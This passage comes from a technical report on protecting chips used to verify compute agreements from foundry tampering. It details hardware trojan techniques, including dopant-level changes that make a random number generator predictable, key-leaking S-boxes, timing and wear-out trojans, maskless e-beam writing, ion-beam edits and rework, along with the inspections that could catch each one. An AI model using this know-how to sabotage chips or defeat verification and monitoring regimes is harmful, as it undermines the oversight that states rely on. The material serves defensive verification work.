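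Inspectors can look for extra exposures by counting them. On an older process, each mask normally exposes each wafer once, so a chip with 30 masks should have 30 exposures. Honest plants sometimes strip a badly printed resist and expose the wafer again, and inspectors would have to be present for those repeats. The count is less informative on leading-edge processes, where one layer may need several masks.

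*ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), describes a way to check the wafers instead. The method builds three-dimensional images from measurements taken during production and compares them with images built from the layout file, to find changes made by swapping or adding masks. This addresses the right problem, but the measurements come from the plant's own machines. Rivals would need instruments that the inspectors controlled, and the measurements would have to cover the trojan's location.

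### Fingerprints

*Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* (Karve, Muthinti and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell from a wafer whether the genuine mask printed it. It is a patent and so a proposal, though it includes microscope images of test patterns on masks and wafers. A trusted mask maker adds rows of bumps, typically 1 to 50 nanometres high and at a chosen spacing, to the edges of some lines. Under a microscope the bumps look like ordinary roughness. The maker can put at least one row in every block of the circuit, so that replacing a block would destroy its bumps.

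The bumps change the roughness of the printed lines. The customer, who knows where to look, scans those spots on the wafer and uses the reflected signal to calculate several numbers that describe the roughness. Added together, the numbers form a signature. A representative at the plant could check the first finished wafer before approving the rest of the order, then test later wafers at random.

The scheme has a calibration problem for rival states. The customer learns which signature to expect by printing with the genuine mask in a controlled environment, but the suspect plant may be the only one that runs the process. Inspectors could address this by watching the plant print a few calibration wafers.

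Copying is a more serious worry. A state that holds the mask can try to copy every edge, bumps included. It then wouldn't have to find every fingerprint among the mask's billions of features, which Karve and colleagues argue is nearly impossible. Copying at a scale of a few nanometres would be difficult, so the fingerprint would still make substitution more expensive. It would do little against an extra exposure, because the genuine mask would still have printed the wafer and left its signature. A small repair to the mask away from the bumps would also leave the fingerprint intact.

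Inspectors could also identify a mask by small errors in the placement of its shapes. No mask writer places every shape exactly, and KLA sells machines that measure these errors, even through the pellicle. Inspectors could measure a few thousand points, keep secret which ones they chose, and measure them again whenever the mask came back. Some of the errors come from the mask writer and might recur in a copy made on the same machine, so somebody would have to test how well the method tells two copies apart. The method identifies only the mask in the pod, so it complements seals but cannot show which mask printed a wafer.

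### Joint custody and the inspection machine

Under joint custody, both states would attend the final inspection, seal each pod and keep the pods in a cabinet that neither could open alone. When a batch needed a mask, representatives of both states would break the pod's seal, watch the mask go into the scanner and reseal the pod afterwards. Scanners can hold several masks, so the representatives would also have to check that no others were inside. After the production run, they would inspect the whole set of masks again.

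For a simple chip, this is a manageable amount of work. Suppose the agreement requires a million verification chips of 25 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 2,500 of them, so the plant needs 400 wafers, or 16 batches of 25, if none are faulty. Each batch needs all 30 masks, so the plant has to load a mask into a scanner 480 times. The exposures take about 40 hours at the speed AnandTech gives, spread over weeks or months. If the plant set aside one or two scanners for the work, inspectors could seal them between batches. They would still have to make sure that the wafers did not go through another scanner elsewhere in the building.

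Neither the plant nor the other state should own the inspection machine alone. If the plant owned it, the plant could program it to ignore certain coordinates or load a different reference file. If the other state owned it, that state could invent a defect to discredit the plant, and the plant would worry about having a rival's machine near its other customers' masks. A complete set of 30 masks weighs about 10 kilograms without its pods, so the two sides could take it under seal to a machine in a third country.

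They should not fully trust that machine either. Each side could copy the raw pictures and run the comparison on its own computers. At one byte per pixel, the pictures of an advanced mask take up 20 to 30 terabytes, and those of an older mask take up less. To check that the pictures are real, each side could bring a test mask with deliberate faults in places known only to itself.

The states could go further and have the masks made in a third country. Foundries already buy masks from outside suppliers such as Photronics, which has eleven factories in Taiwan, China, South Korea, the United States and Europe. This would be harder for the most advanced chips, since some manufacturers make their own masks. With an outside mask shop, the foundry would no longer write or repair the masks, but its government could still have a second mask written elsewhere and substituted for the original.

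### Whether masks are the best single point to watch

Inspectors have good reason to concentrate on the masks. Inspecting a mask once covers every chip it prints, while taking a chip apart covers only that chip and destroys it. Some changes, such as a misplaced doped region, are also much easier to see as shapes on a mask than in finished silicon. Seven of the first eleven masks in the GF180MCU table control where dopants go.

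Even if every inspected mask is perfect, the plant could have exposed wafers with other masks. If inspectors could make only one check, they would do better to photograph randomly chosen finished chips, because the pictures show an altered wire whether it came from an altered mask, a substitute mask or an extra exposure. Mask inspection is most valuable as a second check, particularly against a trojan in one chip position. If inspectors also control what goes into the scanners, the masks are probably the best place inside the plant to prevent changes to the chip's geometry.

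Some attacks need no false mask. The plant can write on the wafer with an electron beam, without masks, or it can use the right masks with the wrong recipe or swap the die during packaging.

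## Changes to doping and transistor properties

A wrong shape on a mask that controls doping can disable a circuit and leave hardly any visible trace on the finished chip. It changes only the impurities in the silicon, so the metal, the transistors' outlines and the positions of the cells all still match the approved layout.

### How the wrong dopant fixes a gate's output

An inverter, the simplest standard cell, has two transistors. The upper one connects the output to the supply voltage, which stands for 1, when the input is 0. The lower one connects the output to ground, which stands for 0, when the input is 1. Each transistor occupies a patch of silicon called the active area, and a strip of polysilicon called the gate crosses its middle. The voltage on the gate determines whether current can flow from the source on one side to the drain on the other. Metal plugs called contacts join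 the source and drain to the wiring above.

The upper transistor's p-type source and drain lie in a larger n-type region called a well, which is held at the supply voltage. The lower transistor's n-type source and drain lie in a p-type well, which is held at ground. Normally these voltages don't affect the output, because the boundary between p-type and n-type silicon blocks current between each transistor and its well.

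In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues break the inverter by removing that boundary. They give the upper transistor's source and drain n-type dopant instead of p-type. Both are then the same type as the well, so the output is permanently connected to the supply. The lower transistor would still pull the output towards ground whenever the input was 1, so they also put p-type dopant under its source contact, which connects the contact to the well instead of the transistor. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input, and a similar change can make it always output 0.

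Only the dopant masks differ from the approved ones. The same method works on other gates, and it can weaken a transistor without disabling it, because doping only part of the active area leaves a narrower path for the current. Some commercial chips already use a very similar technique to hide their circuits from reverse engineers. Becker and colleagues cite this as evidence that a foundry could make such changes.

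### A predictable random number generator

Becker and colleagues tried the method on two circuits. One was a random number generator based on the design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. A verification chip would probably need such a generator to create its signing key, and anyone who could predict the numbers could work out the key.

The generator keeps two 128-bit numbers, K and c, in registers made of flip-flops. For each output r it adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with AES, the standard encryption algorithm, using K as the key:

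r = AES_K(c)

The generator then changes K and c with two more encryptions. After at most 512 outputs, it mixes in fresh randomness from a physical noise source. The chance of guessing an output is 1 in 2^128.

The trojan fixes all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker has chosen. The output is still 128 bits long but can take only 2^n different values, all of which the attacker can compute. If n is 32, there are about 4.3 billion values, which a computer that tries a billion a second can get through in about four seconds. The numbers look random to everybody else because AES turns inputs that differ by a few bits into completely different outputs. The output passed all the tests in the NIST suite, a standard set of statistical checks for random numbers, when n was set to 32.

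That result is weaker than it sounds, because the suite doesn't check whether a whole 128-bit output ever repeats. An untampered generator would almost never repeat one. With n at 32, the first repeat should come after roughly 80,000 outputs, which an inspector could collect in moments. The attacker can choose a larger n, but the inspector's work grows much more slowly than the attacker's. With n at 64, a state with 10,000 of those computers would need three weeks to try every value, while the inspector would expect a repeat within about five billion outputs, or less than 100 gigabytes of data. The designers only have to let inspectors read the raw numbers. The check takes very little work, but passing it would not rule out tampering, because a plant that expected it could look for a different weakness that produces no repeats.

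The trojan also has to pass the generator's built-in self-test. Intel left out the usual test connections because they could undermine the generator's security, so the chip tests itself each time it powers up. It feeds a known sequence through the circuit, computes a 32-bit checksum of four outputs and compares it with a stored value. A wrong circuit has a 1 in 2^32 chance of producing the right checksum, so the attacker simulates different sets of frozen values until one matches, which takes about two billion attempts on average. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing defects, so it raises no suspicion.

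Two states could make this much harder by specifying a longer, cryptographic checksum, or by testing with inputs that the plant can't know in advance. The attacker could instead freeze the self-test's error signal. Becker and colleagues point out that this might look suspicious, since self-tests usually find some defects, but a plant that controls its own defect records could invent defects.

The researchers changed the layout of a flip-flop from a public 45 nm cell library, altering four of its 32 transistors, but did not build this generator. The other 28 transistors still switch normally, so the flip-flop's power consumption stays similar. With n at 32, the attacker has to freeze 224 of the 256 flip-flops in the two registers. An inspector who can see dopants and thinks to check these registers would find the trojan easily, because three flip-flops picked at random would include a frozen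 one more than 99% of the time.

### A cipher that leaks its key

The second circuit was an S-box, the part of AES that replaces each byte with another. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, and an attacker who measures it many times can often deduce the key. Becker and colleagues therefore used an S-box with a defence against this attack. The circuit computes every signal together with its opposite, resets both between clock ticks, and uses a random bit to decide which wire carries which.

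They altered two small gates inside one of the S-box's logic elements, turning some transistors into permanent connections to the supply and weakening others. For one combination of inputs, current then flows straight from the supply to ground. The weakened transistors can't raise the output enough to turn the 0 into a 1, so the gate still gives the right answer, but it uses about twice the normal power, even at a clock speed of 10 GHz. The random bit doesn't affect when this happens.

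In simulated power measurements, an attacker who knew about the trojan could pick out the correct key with a correlation of more than 0.99. For attackers who didn't know about it, the most common attacks worked no better than on the clean design. No functional test can find this trojan, because every gate computes what it should. The inspector also can't narrow the search to a pair of registers, because a single altered logic element is enough and it could be in any of several places.

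An attacker must measure the chip's power consumption to exploit the leak, and this requirement protects many commercial products reasonably well. It gives less protection to a verification chip in a data centre that belongs to the same state as the plant. That state could insert the leak during manufacturing and then take as long as it needed to read the key, unless the chip's enclosure kept the state's instruments away from the power supply.

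### Making dopants visible

Becker and colleagues argued that inspectors could not find these changes by taking chips apart. The usual images show metal, polysilicon and active areas but not the type of dopant. They conceded that a dedicated setup might eventually reveal the dopant type but thought this impractical for millions of small transistors. If they were right, inspectors could not certify even one chip as a golden reference.

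A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can tell the dopants apart. The test chip, made in a 180 nm process, contained a hundred small circuits and no trojan. The circuits deliberately use the wrong dopants to hide their function from reverse engineers, on the same principle as the frozen inverter. They worked in silicon, so the principle is proven even though Becker and colleagues built nothing.

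The team polished the chip down to the contacts. The different versions looked nearly identical under an optical microscope, but under an electron microscope the contacts differed in brightness because of an effect called passive voltage contrast. At a suitable setting, the microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of a contact than it delivers, so the contact becomes positively charged unless electrons flow in from the silicon below. A contact on a large conducting region gets plenty of electrons and stays bright. If a boundary between p-type and n-type silicon restricts the supply, the contact charges up, pulls back some of the escaping electrons and looks dark.

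Sugawara and colleagues report these shades for the four possible combinations of dopant and well:

| Dopant and well | Normal use | At 1,500 times magnification | At 6,000 times and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-type in n-well | Upper transistor | White | Dark grey |
| n-type in p-well | Lower transistor | Black | Black |
| n-type in n-well | Connection to the well | Black | Light grey |
| p-type in p-well | Connection to the well | Black | White |

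Telling all four apart takes four times the magnification in each direction, and therefore up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. Finding the frozen gates may not require that many, although people have since quoted this upper limit as the work needed to find a dopant trojan. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) applies it to any imaging of the contact layer and concludes that the method is extremely difficult in practice for large, advanced designs. But whether a frozen gate is stuck at 1 or at 0, the attacker has put n-type dopant under a contact in the n-well where the layout calls for p-type. According to the table, that contact should be black instead of white even at the lower magnification, where the contact layer takes about as much imaging as the lowest metal layer.

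A small chip requires a manageable number of images. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates needs 77 at the lower magnification. At that rate, a chip with a million gates needs about 5,200 images, or 83,000 if inspectors want to separate all four combinations. If each image takes half a minute, one microscope would need two days for the smaller set or four weeks for the larger. The estimate is for a 180 nm process. The team expects it to scale to advanced processes but did not test any.

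### Smaller transistors and FinFETs

Laboratories can now see dopants in far smaller transistors than they could in 2014, but only in a few transistors at a time. Most advanced chips of the past decade use FinFETs, in which current runs through thin upright fins of silicon with the gate wrapped around them. The doped regions are tiny and don't show up well in images taken from above.

Engineers who investigate failed chips can examine doping in several ways. *A Strategic Review of a Novel Sample Preparation Method for Dopant Profiling* (Adhikari, Kaszuba and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chip maker GlobalFoundries prepares FinFETs for scanning capacitance microscopy, which moves a fine tip across a cut surface and measures its electrical response. Analysts have used this kind of microscope to find a doping defect in a single fin of a 14 nm memory cell. Another method measures the current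 that an electron beam produces inside the transistor. *Localization of Subtle Front-End FinFET Defects Using EBIC* (2024) recommends this method as an alternative for isolating dopant anomalies, although the defect located in that study was a crack. The October 2026 programme of the International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis included a paper by William Hubbard on imaging dopant interfaces in 5 nm FinFETs with a related method.

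These engineers usually know roughly where to look, because a failed test has identified the faulty memory cell or circuit. Inspectors searching for a trojan that passes every test have no failure to guide them. They could examine a few places where tampering would do the most damage, such as the registers of the random number generator. That would work well against a trojan that has to alter hundreds of flip-flops, but poorly against a leak in a single gate.

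Dorschel and colleagues (2026) expect dopant-sensitive imaging of an entire die to be extremely costly and operationally challenging, requiring more preparation and microscope time and destroying more samples. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers dies down to 28 nm. They also say that such images could distinguish some of the standard cells that look identical in ordinary images, so inspectors could use them for more than detecting wrong dopants.

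In *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration*, engineers from the microscope maker Zeiss and the chip maker Infineon found that the contrast in images of a silicon doping reference sample depended very strongly on the working distance between the microscope and the sample (Johnson, Arnold and colleagues, 2026). Inspectors who compared shades of grey across thousands of images would therefore also have to hold such conditions steady, or they would mistake a tilted sample for a trojan. They can reduce the problem by comparing each contact with its neighbours in the same image.

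Inspecting a chip with a laser might avoid the need to strip it down to its contacts. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes scanning a laser over the chip and measuring the reflected light, which depends partly on the doping of the silicon. The paper suggests that this should reveal dopant trojans, but the researchers could not test it because they had no chip with such a change. A laser resolves much less detail than an electron beam, so the method seems better suited to the larger transistors of an older process.

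The need to check doping is another strong reason to make verification chips on an old process. Inspectors could plausibly check every contact on a 180 nm chip for the wrong type of dopant, but on a 5 nm chip they would be limited to a few samples of the most sensitive circuits.

### Transistors that are only slightly wrong

A parametric trojan changes only the electrical properties of existing transistors, without adding any circuitry. Becker and colleagues' leaking S-box relied partly on this method, weakening some of its transistors. Other researchers have designed trojans in which every altered gate keeps the correct type of dopant and works correctly under normal conditions. Voltage contrast would probably not detect these trojans, because it shows whether a contact sits on p-type or n-type silicon, and the type still matches the layout.

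*Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2014) describes weakening a few gates so that they fail before all the others when the supply voltage drops. The attacker lowers the voltage, collects some faulty encryptions and compares them with correct ones to work out the key. An attack like this normally requires a precise instrument such as a laser, because the error has to occur in the right place at the right moment. Here, the weakened gates make the error occur in the right place. In PRINCE, a small cipher with ten main rounds, the error must affect one particular group of four bits in the eighth or ninth round, and weakening three inverters can be enough.

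The errors are rare. Kumar and colleagues give a probability of 0.001 for a 20% drop in voltage, and their conference slides give about 0.00001 for a 10% drop. Four or five usable errors reveal the key, so the attacker needs thousands of encryptions at the 20% drop and hundreds of thousands at the 10% drop, which is not many for a chip. An inspector who lowered the voltage and saw an occasional error would have no reason to suspect a trojan, because chips without one also make errors when the voltage is too low. A voltage alarm on the chip would not help much, since ordinary noise on the power supply causes drops of about 10%. The best defences are to limit how many encryptions the chip will perform and to change its keys often, although neither helps inspectors detect tampering.

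All of this comes from circuit simulation. The slides list experiments in silicon as future work.

Timing can also act as a trigger. Chips run on a clock, and a signal has to pass through all the gates on its path before the next tick. A design from 2016 uses this to corrupt a circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers. Software searches for a path through the multiplier that random inputs rarely use, then slows the gates along it. It spreads the delay across those gates so that other signals passing through them still arrive in time. The result is late, and therefore wrong, only for certain sequences of inputs.

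The designers simulated 260 million random inputs, which took more than 240 hours, and never saw a late result. The trigger their software calculated produced one immediately. They also worked out how an attacker could use such errors to steal a server's secret key. The attacker sends the server specially chosen values when the two sides set up a connection, and each success or failure reveals one more bit of the key. But the slow gates existed only in simulation. A foundry would have to slow each real gate by about the right amount on every chip, even though transistor speed varies from chip to chip.

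Ghandali, Moos and colleagues took this idea further in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* and had a foundry make chips, one design at 90 nm and another at 65 nm. Each runs the cipher PRESENT with a defence called masking, which splits every secret value into three random shares. No part of the circuit handles all three, so the power consumption should not reveal the secret. The defence works only if the shares remain evenly distributed, so the circuit adds correction terms to keep them that way.

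The trojan delays one of those terms. The term still arrives in time at the normal clock speed, but if the attacker raises the clock speed, it arrives too late in both places that use it. The two errors cancel, so the chip still encrypts correctly, but the shares are no longer evenly distributed and the power consumption begins to depend on the secret.

The chips behaved as intended. At 25 MHz, neither showed the leak that masking is meant to prevent, even after 50 million power measurements on the 90 nm chip and 80 million on the 65 nm chip. Both leaked at higher clock speeds, the 90 nm chip at 85 MHz and the 65 nm chip at 50 MHz. Ghandali and colleagues recovered a four-bit piece of the key from about 25 million measurements on the 90 nm chip and 40 million on the 65 nm chip.

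However, they created some of the delay by adding delay gates, cells that only hold up a signal, rather than by altering transistors. These gates enlarged the cipher by 0.36 to 0.37%. They added them partly because the chips' input cells could not carry a clock fast enough to trigger a subtler trojan. Manufacturing a chip is also slow and expensive, and they wanted it to work the first time without depending on a foundry's imperfect timing models. The chips are therefore good evidence that a late correction term exposes the key, but they provide no evidence that a foundry could cause the delay invisibly. An inspector who overlaid images of the chip on the clean layout would have a good chance of finding the extra gates.

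The delay was also very large. The clean S-box could run at speeds in the gigahertz range, while the 65 nm chip with the trojan became unstable above 33 MHz and gave correct answers again above 38 MHz. An untampered chip that fails at one speed should not recover at a higher one, so inspectors could look for such a recovery by slowly raising the clock speed. With a subtler trojan, the unstable range might be too narrow to notice, or the clock might not go high enough to reach it.

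A foundry would find some of this easier than academics do, because it knows its own process and writes the timing models that designers rely on. Momin, Bronchain and Standaert warn in *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan based on a Statistical Fault Attack* that a foundry could deliberately supply models that show its transistors as slower than they are, then use the hidden margin to rearrange the delays. It could also blame any remaining slowness on ordinary manufacturing variation. The researchers tested their trojan on a programmable chip by adding logic and delay, so they too have not shown that altered transistors would work.

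### What an inspector could catch before the wafer is finished

The plant can make most of these changes by altering the data for a doping layer, and inspectors can catch that before the plant processes any wafers. In a typical digital layout, transistors of the same type sit side by side in long rows, and the openings on the doping masks are long strips over these rows. A gate with the wrong dopant appears as a gap in one strip and an extra patch on another mask. Doping less of a transistor's area to weaken it also changes the mask shapes, but by less, so inspectors would have to set a tight tolerance. They would also need the plant's rules for the doping layers that software generates.

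Changes to doping can also slow a logic gate. Many chips mix fast transistors with slower ones that have a higher threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor switches on. The foundry sets this threshold partly by doping, so it could turn a fast logic gate into a slow one by changing a shape on a mask that the process already uses.

If the data is clean but the plant alters the doping mask, a full inspection of the mask finds the same gap or patch. Joint custody then makes it harder for the plant to use another mask. If it does so anyway, inspectors have a short time to see the result on the wafer. After the plant develops the resist and before it implants the dopant, the openings in the resist show exactly where the dopant will go. Once the plant has implanted the dopant and stripped the resist, the pattern is no longer visible under an ordinary microscope. Inspectors could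 photograph a few wafers before implantation and compare them with the approved mask. Somebody would also have to stay with the wafers until they entered the implanter, because the plant could strip the resist after the photograph and print a different pattern.

Inspectors can also check the chip after the plant has made the contacts but before it adds the first layer of metal. The contacts are exposed at this stage, as they were on Sugawara and colleagues' polished chip, so inspectors don't have to take the chip apart. Chip plants already use electron-beam machines at this point to find contacts that fail to connect. The same machines might also detect contacts on the wrong type of silicon, although this would need testing on the process in question. They would be too slow to cover every wafer, so inspectors would choose a few dies at random.

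A changed implant setting leaves no shape to inspect. Inspectors watching the machine would see a normal wafer go in and come out, and would need electrical measurements to find out what dose it had received. The beam's dose and energy apply to every opening on the wafer, so to weaken only a few gates, the plant also needs a mask that exposes just those gates. Kumar and colleagues' version with a lower dopant concentration needs an extra mask and two extra process steps, which inspectors could notice by counting exposures and trips to the implanter. The two states can design the verification chip with a single threshold voltage for each type of transistor, which gives the plant fewer legitimate reasons to implant the same wafer again and makes the count easier to interpret.

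## Which processing steps can carry a targeted change

Most wafer-processing tools, like the implanter, treat the whole wafer alike, and an earlier exposure determines where the treatment takes effect. *Intro to Photolithography*, a training course from the American memory maker Micron, includes part of a step list for making transistor gates. Of sixteen consecutive steps, only one prints a pattern, seven measure or inspect the wafer, and eight deposit films, etch, strip or clean. The full list can exceed a thousand steps, of which a few dozen are exposures.

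### Why a targeted change needs a pattern

Furnaces, the gases that grow or etch films, polishing pads and implanter beams all act on areas far wider than a transistor, so on their own they cannot change one transistor without changing its neighbour a micrometre away. To change only selected transistors, the foundry needs a pattern, which has to come from a mask or from a tool that draws directly on the wafer. Changing a whole-wafer setting instead shifts every similar transistor, including those in the process control monitors, and the shift tends to show up in measurements.

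If this is right, inspectors can concentrate on the exposures and leave most of the other steps to later tests. But this conclusion is inferred from how the tools work, without experimental evidence, and it needs some qualifications.

Some tools can vary their settings across a wafer. For example, a scanner can give each exposure field its own dose, which makes all the lines in that field slightly wider or narrower. This lets the foundry alter selected chips, but it can't target just a few transistors within a chip this way.

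Some structures also form without their own exposure. In Micron's list, the plant makes spacers (thin insulating walls beside each gate) by coating the whole wafer with oxide and etching it back until only the walls remain. The exposure that printed the gates still determines where the spacers form.

The more serious difficulty is that a whole-wafer step can affect different structures differently. If the agreed layout already contains a weak spot, a uniform change can break the chip only there.

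### Circuits with little margin

Suppose a chip's clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, and a signal takes 9 nanoseconds to get through the slowest path and less than 7 to get through any other. If the foundry makes all transistors 12% slower, the slowest path takes 10.08 nanoseconds and fails, while the others still finish in under 8.

The plant can do this by editing one recipe, without extra equipment, and the change affects every chip on the wafers processed with that recipe. But the design determines which circuit fails first, so the plant can only exploit a weakness the design already has. A voltage alarm that depends on one transistor's threshold might be a more useful target than ordinary logic.

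Designers already leave some margin. *Device reliability challenges for modern semiconductor circuit design* (Schlünder, 2009) explains that every transistor's electrical properties must stay within a window, and that manufacturing variation and ageing both use up part of it. A verification chip can have a wide window because it doesn't have to be fast. With a clock tick every 20 nanoseconds, the foundry would have to make the transistors more than twice as slow to break the same path, and any electrical measurement would reveal the change.

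### Chips that wear out early

*Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) proposes altering process steps so that some or all chips on a wafer wear out within months or a few years, instead of lasting ten years or more. It lists four kinds of wear. In hot carrier injection, fast-moving electrons lodge in the insulating layer under a transistor's gate and slow the transistor down. Negative bias temperature instability causes similar damage, mostly in p-type transistors that are hot and switched on. In oxide breakdown, a conducting path forms through the insulator. In electromigration, the current pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks or touches its neighbour.

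Small changes to the process could be enough, because lifetime depends exponentially on some properties of the material. For electromigration, the median time to failure is

MTTF = A × j^(−n) × exp(E / kT)

Here j is the current density, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. E is the energy an atom needs to start moving, and A and n depend on the metal and the process. At 100 °C, poorer metal that lowers E by 0.1 electronvolts shortens the wire's lifetime by a factor of about 22, from ten years to just over five months.

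The gate insulator is another candidate. Plants often add nitrogen to it, and a second 2009 paper from the same team, *Hardware Trojan by Hot Carrier Injection*, explains that the right amount protects against hot carriers. Too much worsens the other kind of transistor ageing, so a plant could shorten a chip's life by adding either too little or too much. Again, this would need only an edited recipe and would affect whole wafers.

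According to that paper, an attacker who wants to wear out particular transistors also has to change the design, for instance by supplying those transistors with a higher voltage. The same is true of wires. *Toward Security Closure in the Face of Reliability Effects* (Lienig, Rothe and colleagues, 2021) reviews electromigration trojans that others had modelled. In one, an attacker attaches an unused piece of metal, 15 by 3 micrometres, to the end of a wire that would otherwise never fail, and the wire fails after about 265 days. In another, moving a wire to a lower layer shortens its life by about 40%. Both attacks change shapes on a mask.

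However, an attacker can choose which parts of a chip wear out after it leaves the plant. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) describes software written to age chosen paths in a processor until signals arrive late. Designers' safety margins allow for ordinary wear but not for a program that keeps the same few transistors under stress. If the plant had already weakened the whole wafer, such a program would need less time, and the two together would amount to a targeted attack without a false mask. The state that hosts a verification chip controls much of the data the chip processes and the temperature around it. This is the most serious exception to the argument. The best protection is to let the chip run only the agreed program and to seal it in an enclosure that monitors its temperature and supply voltage.

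Ageing is still a poor way to forge records. Lienig and colleagues point out that the time of failure varies a great deal, and a worn-out chip will usually stop or make errors rather than sign a convincing false record. Ageing could give a state an excuse for a gap in monitoring, because early failures are hard to tell from ordinary ones. An agreement can remove most of that benefit by requiring the AI chips to stop whenever their verification chip does. Wear might also help someone steal a key. In simulations of a 14 nm AES circuit, Lienig and colleagues found that aged transistors made it easier to deduce the key from power measurements, although earlier studies disagree on whether ageing helps or hinders such attacks.

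There is little evidence that a plant could do this deliberately. The 2009 papers report no test chips, and *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* leaves simulation of the process changes to future work. In *Process reliability based trojans through NBTI and HCI effects* (2010), Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues returned to the two kinds of transistor ageing.

Routine production tests would miss a change that shortens a chip's life, because even accelerated ageing takes days, but inspectors have more time. *Hardware Trojan by Hot Carrier Injection* describes a test that keeps chips at −55 °C and maximum supply voltage for 160 to 240 hours, with pauses to measure them. If they have deteriorated, baking them at 250 °C for a day shows whether hot carriers were responsible, because the heat partly or fully reverses that damage. The test cannot distinguish sabotage from poor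 workmanship. It also ruins the chips, but if the foundry has weakened whole wafers, testing a few chips from each batch should be enough to reveal it.

### Writing on the wafer without a mask

Electron-beam writers don't use masks, so inspecting masks would not stop someone from using one to alter a chip. Their limitation has always been speed, never resolution, according to de Boer (2023) in *Multi e-beam direct write*. Multibeam's *Our Products* lists a current machine that draws isolated features down to 30 nanometres and typically processes one or two wafers an hour in each writing chamber. At two wafers an hour, one chamber would take more than eight days to draw a complete layer on the 400 wafers needed for a million verification chips. A fast scanner could print the same layer on all 400 in under two hours.

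A trojan needs only a small patch on each chip, and the beam spends little time on areas it leaves blank. Design & Reuse's *eASIC Introduces a Maskless Customization Approach for No-NRE Structured ASIC* reports that the chip company eASIC raised the throughput of such machines about tenfold by writing only vias, which cover about 1% of a layer, instead of metal, which covers at least 30%. Multibeam quotes up to 25 wafers an hour for writing an identity code on each chip, a task similar in size to adding a small circuit. At that speed, the 400 wafers would take 16 hours per layer.

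An electron-beam machine can also make every chip on a wafer different. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a foundry that uses a separate mask to put a trojan in only a small part of a batch, so inspectors who took a few chips apart would probably miss it. With an electron beam, the foundry could scatter the altered chips across the order and would have no extra mask to hide.

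The new pattern must line up with layers that a scanner has already printed, which the machines can do. *Performance validation of Mapper’s FLX-1200* (2019) describes an earlier writer with 65,000 beams that aligned itself using the same marks as ordinary scanners. A small misalignment might remain as a clue, but Multibeam gives a typical error of less than 30% of a line's width, which is hard to see unless inspectors know where to look. The added shape also stays in the chip, where a microscope can find it.

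Keeping the machine away from the wafers is easier. LaPedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, reports that Multibeam aims it at specialised work such as photonics and advanced packaging, and has shipped one to the American foundry SkyWater. A plant making verification chips on an older process doesn't need one, so the agreement could ban them from the building. The smallest version takes up about 27 square metres, including service space, so it would be difficult to hide. Inspectors would also have to account for every wafer, since the plant could send some to a machine elsewhere and bring them back.

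### Editing one chip at a time

A focused ion beam can rewire a chip after the plant has finished it. The beam, usually of gallium ions, mills a hole down to the wiring and cuts a wire, or breaks down a gas to deposit a new metal connection. Engineers use it to test a correction before paying for new masks. According to *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), they can also use it to remove transistors or change their behavior, and to add simple parts such as resistors and capacitors. This can be done on a piece of a wafer or on a finished module, so inspectors would have to watch more than the cleanroom.

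*Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), by EAG Laboratories, which sells the service, says that an edit takes hours and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. EAG has edited 7 nm chips and says that an operator can repeat a proven edit on hundreds of devices. The operator navigates using the layout file, which both states have. On chips with many metal layers, it is often easier to reach the circuit from the back of the chip.

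If an edit takes four hours, one machine running around the clock could alter about 2,200 chips a year. Altering a million chips in a year would take more than 450 machines, each with skilled operators. Akerson (2023) warns in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* that even experts sometimes fail, so the state would also need spare chips and a way to test the results.

The method therefore suits a small change to a few important chips, such as disconnecting an alarm. The edited chip would contain a refilled hole, and often tungsten or platinum where the layout has copper or nothing. Anyone who took that chip apart would see the damage, but a random sample would probably not include it. The states can make such edits much less useful by sealing the finished chips and then drawing lots for where each one goes. A state with 50 altered chips among a million could not then expect one to end up in the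 data centre where it wanted to cheat.

### Printing a layer again

If a resist is badly printed, the plant can strip it and expose the wafer again, which engineers call rework. Micron notes that rework is possible only until the wafer goes on to etching or implantation, after which the plant normally has to scrap a bad wafer.

Rework gives the plant a legitimate reason to expose a wafer twice and to separate some wafers from the rest, though it can't create any pattern that an ordinary exposure can't. Sha, Hsu and colleagues (2006) explain in *A dispatching rule for photolithography scheduling with an on-line rework strategy* that the rejected wafers form a "child lot". The accepted wafers may wait for the child lot or carry on, and the two groups merge later. A malicious plant could reject a few good wafers on purpose, expose them separately with an altered mask, and return them to the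 batch. The plant would need the mask but no other special equipment, and each layer would add only a short delay. The change could affect one wafer or a whole batch.

Plants rework wafers for legitimate reasons often enough that a malicious reprint could pass as routine. Steinke, Calvo and Uhlig (2015), in *Advanced Wet-Etch-Only Process for Complete Tri-Layer Rework*, say that high-volume plants repeatedly rework defective resist at 28 nm. They usually remove the layers beneath the resist as well, because stripping the resist alone leaves residues and roughness. A reprinted wafer can still differ slightly from the others. In the patent *Scanner overlay correction system and method* (2015), Lu, Mou and Tsen calculate a separate alignment correction for reworked wafers. But such a difference shows only that the plant reprinted the layer, possibly for a legitimate reason. Inspectors have to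 look at the new pattern to find out whether the plant used the right mask.

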